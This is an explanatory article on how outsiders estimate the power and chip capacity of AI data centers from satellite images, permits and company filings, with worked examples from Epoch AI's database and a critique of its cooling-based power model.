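# Tracking AI data-center and GPU cluster construction from public evidence

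## What is being measured, and why outsiders have to estimate it

An AI data center is a building or group of neighbouring buildings full of specialised computers that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The largest have the electrical capacity of a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Data center owners seldom publish how many chips a site holds, how much power it needs or whose AI systems run there, so outsiders estimate these things from satellite images, permits, utility filings, company accounts and chip sales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the growth of AI, keeps a public database of such estimates. It covered 99 sites on 30 November 2026. Forecasters use the estimates as an early sign of how large the next AI models can be.

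### From chip to campus

The basic component is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. A server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and servers are stacked in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center.

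Fans and air conditioning cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large outdoor units. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate part of the water, and others use air-cooled chillers, which work like refrigerators and blow the heat off with fans. This equipment makes a modern AI data center hard to hide. Nearby there is usually a row of emergency diesel generators and a substation, the yard of transformers that connects the site to the grid. Some operators also burn natural gas in their own turbines, which is called behind-the-meter power because the electricity never passes through the public grid.

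Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data center if they run AI hardware, have the same chip owner or operator, and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). For example, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) combines weatherproof tents, colocation halls and conventional buildings along the whole length of an Ohio business park into a single total. The definition does not require a network between the buildings, so a large data center is not always one GPU cluster, meaning a group of chips that can work together on a single job.

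### Why forecasters count chips

Developers use AI chips mainly for training, the computation that produces a model, and inference, the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year, and holds that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. Other inputs, such as better algorithms, also matter, but they leave no trace in satellite images.

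Chip counts help forecast when larger training runs will be possible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model with around 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At the H100's peak rate of roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would take 29 days, though real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak rate. If training compute grows fivefold a year for two more years, a run of the same length would need 2.5 million H100s. The opening date of a site that size therefore gives a rough earliest date for such a run.

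The date is only rough. A developer can train for longer on fewer chips or spread one run over several sites, and a site large enough for a record run may be used for inference instead. In the explainer for its database, launched in November 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would stay the norm for two years, though it called this "far from clear".

### What companies disclose

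When Microsoft presented a new data center near Atlanta in November 2025, it declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) what the site had cost or how much electricity it would use. The company said only that the network the site belongs to would be "multigigawatts".

Others have been more precise, usually to investors or on social media. SpaceX, the parent of xAI (now SpaceXAI), listed chips and megawatts for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) matches that figure to seven finished buildings. Elon Musk broke down his company's GPUs by type in a post on X, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another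 660,000 AI GPUs this year*.

Such statements come at irregular times and in whatever unit suits the speaker. They also tend not to distinguish the stages in which a large site opens. Epoch AI complained in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that companies do not always explain these stages, which leaves the public unsure of a site's true capacity at any given time. AI developers' contracts to rent capacity from cloud companies are often secret.

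### Units

Every site has at least two power figures. **IT power** is the peak electrical power of the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). **Facility power** adds cooling, power conversion and other overhead. The ratio between them is the **power usage effectiveness**, or PUE:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

The ratio has two versions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines peak PUE as the capacity of the whole facility divided by the capacity of its computing equipment. Ordinary PUE is the energy the facility used over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment used. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and above.

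Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean anything, so analysts convert them into **H100-equivalents** (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheet gives the H100 twice that speed, 3.958 × 10¹⁵, but that figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs don't use sparsity. The choice of 8-bit numbers also reflects training practice. Inference is more likely to use a shorter format such as 4-bit integers, so two sites with equal H100e can differ in how fast they serve users.

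### Figures that are easy to confuse

Oracle's data center in Abilene, Texas, is part of the Stargate program that supplies OpenAI. Its developer, Crusoe, planned a 1.2 GW campus, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts it at 824 MW. Both figures can be right, because the first may count power for the whole facility and the second only power for IT equipment. Epoch AI estimates that each of the eight buildings has about 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power, which gives totals of 824 MW of IT power and 1,176 MW of facility power.

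Some companies use a third, narrower measure. In its S-1, SpaceX reported "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, and adds networking and other equipment to reach 239 MW of IT power. SpaceX's later quarterly report uses "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026) explains as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power draw of each.

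All of these are capacities, and actual consumption is lower. Epoch AI puts average use at 60 to 80% of capacity, because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance. Its database overview nonetheless describes the largest site as "drawing" a number of megawatts that is its capacity, which could easily lead readers to overestimate electricity demand.

Chip counts can be ambiguous because reports may count dies, GPUs or superchips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each GPU in Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two of them. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two Blackwell GPUs with one ordinary processor. A GB200 NVL72 rack therefore contains 36 superchips, 72 GPUs or 144 dies. Epoch AI has found that a report of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, and it cross-checks each case. Power use can show which unit a report means. SpaceX's first Colossus 2 cluster had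 about 110,000 "GB200 processors" on 210 MW, or 1.9 kilowatts each. A rack of 72 GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, or at least 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, so 1.9 kilowatts is plausible for one GPU but too little for two.

The largest errors come from mixing planned and operating capacity. In January 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI launches world's first Gigawatt AI supercluster to rival OpenAI* reported that Colossus 2 had opened as the first gigawatt-scale cluster. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power that month, and ServerNews's *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that satellite images showed cooling equipment for only about 350 MW. Both figures are far below a gigawatt, even allowing for overhead. Heffernan, citing Epoch AI's database at second hand, lists 1,632 MW as "live" at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) describes the site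 as still under construction and projects 1,632 MW for early 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's site had 369 MW operating in July 2026, with 2,263 MW planned for 2028.

Plans also change. OpenAI intended to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW and then, as Epoch AI recounts, decided to send that capacity elsewhere.

### The chain of inference

To draw conclusions about a future AI model from a photograph of a building site, an outsider has to make a series of inferences, each with its own evidence.

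| Link | What has to be established | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Location of the site and start of work | News reports, satellite images, permits |
| Building | Number of buildings and their progress | Satellite images, building permits, blueprints |
| Power | Electrical capacity of the computing equipment | Visible cooling units, air permits for generators and turbines, substations, utility filings |
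| Chips | Type and number | Company statements, estimates of chip sales to each owner |
| Computing capacity | Total in H100e | Chip data sheets, applied to the chip count |
| User | Company whose work runs on the chips | Announced contracts, securities filings, press reports |
| Training run | Share of the chips at work on one model | Occasional statements by developers and owners |
| Model | Released system that came out of the run | Developers' statements, release dates |

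Abilene is one of the best-documented cases. Satellite images show that land clearing began at the end of May 2024. By June 2025 chillers stood beside Building 1, and Oracle was delivering the first racks. In late September Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, without confirming that both of its buildings were complete. Epoch AI judged that only Building 1 was complete, because cars were neatly parked around it while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. For Building 2, Epoch AI took a December completion date from a state filing and checked it against later images. On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer, which matches the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings as operational from 1 November, based only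 on the roughly seven months that Building 3 took from a similar stage.

The link from chips to user is weaker, because the builder, the chip owner and the user can be different companies. QTS, a data center developer, built the Atlanta site, and Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) names OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users. The owner and the user can even be competitors. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, its older Memphis site, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

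The buildings offer almost no evidence of what their users do with the chips. A site can run many jobs in parallel or divide its chips among customers, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so its total capacity is the most that any one training run there could use. The capacity estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 1,000 MW means a range from about 710 to 1,400 MW.

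### The largest sites at the end of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The five largest sites accounted for 28% of the IT power. If the sites used 60 to 80% of their facility power on average, they would consume roughly 12 to 16 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a wide margin of error, so the global total is considerably larger.

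| Site | Chip owner | User | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
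| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips do fewer operations per watt than Abilene's Nvidia chips. Ranking sites by megawatts is therefore a poor way to tell where the largest training run could take place. Each site in the table is also within a factor of 1.4 of the next, so the order could easily be wrong.

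The list changes quickly. Three days earlier, Epoch AI listed 96 sites totaling 15.1 GW, with New Carlisle first, Colossus 2 second at 946 MW and Prometheus outside the top five by power. Part of the change came from a forecast increase reaching its scheduled date. Epoch AI's profile of Prometheus, last updated on 2 October, already included a rise from 471 to 676 MW on 30 November, based on documents giving late 2026 as the planned date for the site's two gas plants. The latest drone images it cites, from 8 September, showed turbines running at one plant and idle at the other.

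## Finding sites and dating their construction from satellite images

Researchers usually learn of a data center from a news story or a permit, then look for it in satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, this is because the buildings can look too generic to identify without knowing roughly where they are. Images are much more useful once the search has narrowed to a city or county.

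### The first hint

There is no public list of planned data centers to download, as there is for power plants, according to *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Cleanview adds that developers often operate through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta, for example, has used the name Wildcat LLC.

Epoch AI looks for sites using hints from company announcements, news reports, social media and other firms' databases. It also finds some by accident. While searching for Meta's Prometheus buildings, it came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

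Hints about a site's location are often only approximate. If Epoch AI can't find the site in published images, it uses AI tools to search for documents and often finds a permit with a more precise address.

### A worked example: Madison County, Mississippi

Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, then read that some were in Madison County. Using Google Earth, it looked at satellite and aerial images of a large part of the county at once and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. When it zoomed in, it saw buildings that could be data centers. It compared them with an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana and took the match as confirmation.

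The search was quick because the site was still under construction and bare soil is easy to spot from above. A finished building in an industrial district would have been harder to notice. The last step also relied on Amazon repeating its designs, so it would not work for a company's first data center or for one in a converted factory.

Epoch AI runs similar searches on images from Sentinel-2, a group of European Space Agency satellites. The images are free, frequent and recent, but each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, so a large building is only a small block of pixels. Epoch AI has also used them, along with published photos and blueprints, to measure the land area of Colossus 1, Stargate Abilene and Meta's Hyperion. Community groups can do the same work. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy organisation, held a public webinar called *Using Satellite Imagery for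 Data Center and Land Use Tracking*.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features.

**Cooling equipment** usually stands on the roof or on the ground around the building, and appears as rectangular units with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers have a few large fans each, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, such as the 24 on each unit at Abilene.

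**Backup generators** are also rectangular, but they are thinner and have no fans. They stand in regular rows along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

**A substation** in the United States is usually a grey slab with metal frames, boxes and cables on top. In China a rectangular building often covers it, and in the UAE operators may put it indoors because of the heat. A substation next to a data hall may serve an unrelated neighbour, so it is weak evidence without the other two features.

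Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A site without turbines may still be a data center, because many data centers get their electricity from power plants elsewhere.

### What each resolution can show

| Type of image | Access | What an analyst can see |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m per pixel | Free | Cleared land, new roads, outlines of buildings, roofs |
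| Google Earth, resolution not displayed | Free, but the user cannot choose the dates | Foundations, steelwork, building shapes, often equipment |
| Commercial images, about 50 cm | Paid | Data halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers |
| Commercial images, 30 cm or finer | Paid | Individual fans on cooling units |
| Thermal satellite images, 3.5 m at best | Paid | Buildings and equipment that give off heat |

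Researchers pay for the sharpest images so that they can see details such as cooling fans. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans to model a site's power. The cooling tower fans at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 metres across, which is about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel but 18 pixels in a 30 cm image. Fans on air-cooled chillers are smaller.

Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image often costs several hundred to several thousand dollars in total. Epoch AI buys existing images and pays for new ones of particular sites. Older images are easier to get than new ones, which makes it cheaper to reconstruct a project's history than to follow its progress.

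### Dating the work

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages an analyst can track: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to date land clearing and the appearance of buildings. Dating the installation of cooling equipment, which comes closest to the opening, requires much sharper images.

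Satellite images can only place an event between two dates. If one image shows bare ground beside a building and the next shows chillers, the crew installed them between the two. With Sentinel-2 that gap may be short if the sky is clear. With paid images it can be many months, so the date that matters most to forecasters is often the least precise. Epoch AI's profile of the Omaha site dates the start of land clearing to 25 November 2021 and the first building to 8 April 2024, more than 28 months later. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had only five high-resolution images of the site. It fills such gaps with regulatory filings and evidence of when particular chips became available.

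Satellite images can also reveal delays. Epoch AI found that construction of the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and concluded that the phase would take longer than Microsoft first planned.

Satellite images can show the inside of a data hall only during construction. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could use images of the exposed foundations to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold. Neither of its case studies includes such an estimate.

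### Checking whether a site is running

Installed cooling equipment does not prove that a data center is operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a data center under construction in Vineland, New Jersey. One building, with a planned capacity of 50 MW and a reported start date of October 2025, had cooling units across its roof, but the whole roof was cold in the thermal images. SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating, because a working data center of that size would give off heat visible in the thermal images. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary images are not enough, but the reasoning is sound. The building could still have started up the week after the flight.

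Ordinary images offer weaker clues. A note on one image in Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records colour artifacts on a few fans of Building 1. Those fans may have been spinning, because many satellites capture each colour at a slightly different moment and a moving fan can leave coloured fringes. The note also cites construction equipment and unfinished land around Building 2 as signs that the project was in its final phase. Epoch AI still listed the site's operating capacity as zero.

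Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images for the same purpose, and to identify the exact type of cooling or power equipment. Unlike satellites, drones need access to the airspace. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu, which takes thermal images from orbit, photographed the center and said the heat showed which chillers and transformers were active. The company launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. It eventually wants enough satellites to pass over a site 20 times a day, according to Payload, a space industry publication.

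Thermal images can show whether a building is running or idle, but not whether it is an AI data center or a cryptocurrency mining center, because the computers in both turn electricity into heat.

### Khazna's site in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists, a US non-profit that also analyses satellite images of nuclear sites, used free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2 to check announcements by Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

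| Date | Khazna's announcements | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Work has begun; site operational by the third quarter of 2025 | Outline of the perimeter and a dark line, which a November image shows to be a new road |
| 3 April 2025 | | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete; initial phase due in December 2026 | |
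| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Steelwork nearing completion, with the eastern end still exposed |
| 13 November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The October announcement was accurate, but the claim about the steel was not, according to the federation's analysis. Its 3 April image was taken 18 days before the press release, which leaves some room for doubt, but the images from late May onward are hard to reconcile with finished steelwork. The analysis notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and images cannot settle that.

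The same press release gave a more realistic schedule than the original one. December 2026 is 26 months after the October 2024 announcement, and most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The federation's analysis suggests that companies may be more concerned with marketing at the start of a project and adjust their estimates later. One project is weak evidence for that pattern, but it is a good reason to check an announced opening date before using it in a forecast.

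### xAI's first Colossus site

The second case study tests whether an analyst can identify the equipment at a site that is already running. It uses a 19 October 2025 image of Colossus 1 in Memphis that Epoch AI had annotated. The case study's author had worked on those annotations, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI.

The image shows three substations. In July 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published the capacity of two of them: 8 MW for an existing one and 150 MW for one it planned to build. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This fits the utility's May 2025 announcement that it was building another substation to meet xAI's request for an extra 150 MW. The utility also said that the earlier 150 MW substation was supplying 142 MW.

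The gas turbines were easier to count. The study reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but that aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The October image shows 12. The study concludes that xAI was complying with its permit, but the image supports this only for that day and for the turbines in view. The aerial photographs came from an aeroplane hired by campaigners, although a sharp satellite image could also have shown the extra turbines.

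Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's estimates from this equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published expected capacity of 300 MW but is too wide to determine capacity precisely. The image also shows an unpaved lot west of the main building with what are probably mobile containers, a sign that construction can continue after a site opens.

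### The dispute over chips and power

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their case is that it is hard to determine the number or type of chips, or the power consumption, from an image. The federation replies that images are still valuable for checking construction progress and visible infrastructure, and for broad estimates of capacity.

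The two sides barely disagree about chips. The reply concedes that satellite images can't show GPUs, and Epoch AI doesn't try to identify them that way. It infers the type from which chips the owner was buying when the site opened. Images help date the opening, and an error of a few months could lead Epoch AI to assign a site the wrong generation of chips.

Heim and Pilz are right about power consumption. According to the federation's own study, an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans are turning. Cooling equipment is better evidence of power capacity, because an owner has little reason to install far more cooling than the computers need. Even so, the estimate depends on identifying the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it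 rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, equals about two and a half months of growth in training compute at the fivefold yearly rate. That is tolerable for forecasting when a much larger training run will become possible, but not for telling which of two similar companies is ahead.

### Sites that images miss

Some large data centers lack the usual outdoor cooling equipment. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors. The standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, although Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Cloud and smoke can also hide a site, especially in rainy regions.

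Small sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how a government could find hidden AI chips under an international agreement, estimates that the smallest data center satellites can find is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data center of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building is suspicious.

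A 1 MW data center (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten tested this threshold against results from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to classify buildings as data centers. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four buildings are too few to set a threshold, and they acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which would matter in a search of a whole country. Even at 10 MW, a steady electrical load doesn't identify an AI data center, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants have one too.

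All of this assumes nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if the owner actively conceals them. Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared images promising for finding such sites because the chips give off so much heat.

Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers under 100 MW, which together could have significant computing capacity. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* also quotes this warning. A 50 MW site may be easy to recognise in an image, but someone first has to know where to look. Overlooking sites under 100 MW affects estimates of the world's total computing capacity more than forecasts of the largest training run. A 10 MW data center would hold only about a tenth of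 the computing capacity that Epoch AI thinks xAI used to train Grok 4.

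## From cooling equipment to megawatts to chips

After identifying the cooling units at a data center, an analyst can estimate the number of chips inside with two calculations. The first estimates IT power, the peak electrical power of the computers, from the cooling equipment. The second converts IT power into a number of chips and then into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI publishes its formulas for both.

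### Why cooling equipment reveals power

Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack uses about 132 kilowatts at its peak, based on the 1,833 watts per GPU in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and gives off about as much heat. The cooling system has to remove heat at that rate or the chips will overheat. Owners therefore install enough cooling for the computers' peak load, so the size of the cooling equipment is a guide to IT power even while the chips are idle.

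According to the Uptime Institute, cooling units along the edges of a data hall generally work for racks of up to 20 to 25 kilowatts, so AI racks need the liquid cooling and outdoor units described earlier. In a dry outdoor unit, one that evaporates no water, the heat removed depends on how much air passes and how much the air warms up:

heat removed per second = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × temperature rise

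An analyst can estimate a cooling unit's capacity from above by the number and width of its fans, because more or wider fans move more air. AMCA (2025), a trade association for makers of fans and similar equipment, notes that large fans can move much more air at lower speeds. Johnson Controls advertises an air-cooled chiller with up to 3.5 MW of cooling, so a data center with 100 MW of IT power would need about 30 of these chillers.

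The cooling system has to remove slightly more heat than the computers produce, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. This heat load is less than the facility's total electricity use, which also includes the power that runs the cooling. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling accounts for 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to computers. At a site with 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power, cooling would use 24 to 32 MW, leaving 8 to 16 MW for electrical losses, lighting and other uses. If all of that remainder became heat inside the buildings, the cooling would have to remove about 108 to 116 MW.

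### The cooling model

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression to fit formulas that predict a unit's cooling capacity from its visible features. The inputs are the unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. The formula for air-cooled chillers predicts capacity from the number of fans, and cooling towers have a separate formula.

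The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, and it allows for the extra heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large fleets of data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value. The 1.4 is Epoch AI's average of the Uptime Institute's 1.44 and SemiAnalysis's 1.35 for data centers with Nvidia chips. Peak PUE varies mainly because of cooling equipment, as air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

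The assumed peak PUE doesn't affect estimates of IT power from cooling units, but it substantially affects estimates from facility power. A reported facility power of 140 MW implies 100 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and 117 MW at 1.2.

### A worked example: Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, beside a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. To check this, Epoch AI used a state permit document that lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute.

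The conversion from water to power uses the cooling tower ton, an industry unit equal to 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts. By convention, one ton corresponds to a flow of 3 gpm:

144,480 gpm ÷ 3 gpm per ton = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The convention assumes the tower cools the water by about 10 °F (5.6 °C). A tower that cools it more removes more heat at the same flow, so 211.7 MW is a nominal figure. The model's result is within 1% of it.

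However, the permit's flow covers twice as many towers as Epoch AI describes. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department for Westwood Solutions LLC, lists 14 towers at two buildings. Each tower has two cells with a flow of 5,160 gpm each, for a total of 144,480 gpm. The seven towers at one building would account for half of that flow, which corresponds to 106 MW.

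The model's 210.5 MW is much more likely to be its result for all 14 towers than a twofold overestimate for seven. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the first two buildings at 79 MW of IT power, and a building that size would not need 210 MW of cooling. Divided among 14 towers, the result is 15.0 MW per tower, compared with 15.1 MW from the permit. The model therefore agrees well with the permit, but Epoch AI's description gives the wrong number of towers.

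The building's 105 MW of cooling is 1.33 times its 79 MW of IT power, but this ratio should be below peak PUE, which is 1.2 by default for Google. Spare equipment could explain the discrepancy. If one of the seven towers is a backup, the other six provide about 90 MW and the ratio falls to 1.14. Epoch AI may also have used a higher peak PUE for this site or relied partly on other evidence. Cleanview lists 87 MW for the first building but doesn't specify whether this is IT or facility power, so its figure doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

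The same arithmetic can give an early estimate for unbuilt buildings. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* notice proposed a permit for 24 more two-cell towers at the site. If each tower is the same size as the first 14, they would add about 363 MW of cooling. At the first two buildings' ratio of cooling to IT power, that would support roughly 270 MW of IT power, somewhat more than the 237 MW that Epoch AI estimates for Buildings 3 to 5 together.

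### How accurate the cooling model is

Capacity estimates based on product specifications can be far off. According to Epoch AI, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on operating conditions such as the temperature of the water and the outside air.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's results matched it almost perfectly. In other cases it compared the model's results with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118% of that value. If these errors are typical, a result of 100 MW corresponds to a reference value between about 85 and 130 MW.

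These figures probably make the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site. Epoch AI discloses that the largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. Tuning a formula to a group of sites improves its fit to those sites, whether or not it improves the fit to others. A stronger test would keep some sites out of the tuning and measure the errors there. Some of the reference values are also estimates, because converting a chip count into IT power requires assumptions about the rest of the equipment.

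Epoch AI's broader figure is that 80% of its IT power estimates, including those not based on cooling equipment, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even if this is right, about 20 of the 99 sites in the database would have larger errors. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve for ratios), a factor of about 1.7 would cover 95% of sites.

Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel out in a total, but only if they are unrelated. If the formula for air-cooled chillers were 15% too high, the estimate for every site with those chillers would be too high, and adding more sites would not cancel the error.

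The best protection against errors in a cooling-based estimate is to check it with a second method. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power and the generating equipment about 900 MW. It listed the site at 946 MW, which corresponds to the power of the GPU servers in SpaceX's expansion plans. The lowest of the three figures is 10% below the highest. The forecast for the site has a similar gap. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected 1,531 MW for early 2027, although the cooling it expected to see by then would support only about 1,390 MW. It suggested that mobile coolers could make up the difference.

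### The mistake in Wisconsin

All the error figures assume that the analyst has identified the type of cooling unit correctly. Epoch AI mistakenly estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it used the model for evaporative towers on air-cooled condensers. Both types look like groups of large fans from above, but a fan on an evaporative tower can remove much more heat than a fan of the same size on an air-cooled unit. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, as much as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10 °C.

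Epoch AI now puts the operating building at 369 MW, a quarter of the mistaken result. It bases this estimate on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings, and the availability and efficiency of chips. It doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for the site. Lockwood's technical notes on Fairwater describe closed-loop dry coolers on two "fins" beside the cooling building, with dry cooling for over 90% of the facility. Lockwood also uses photographs to identify the site as a 450 MW project in Mount Pleasant. If 450 MW is facility power, it is close to Epoch AI's estimate multiplied by 1.2, which is 443 MW.

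The grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. The closeness of this figure to the 1.5 GW estimate is a coincidence and doesn't support the estimate, because MISO's figure covers the whole location rather than the cooling units at one building.

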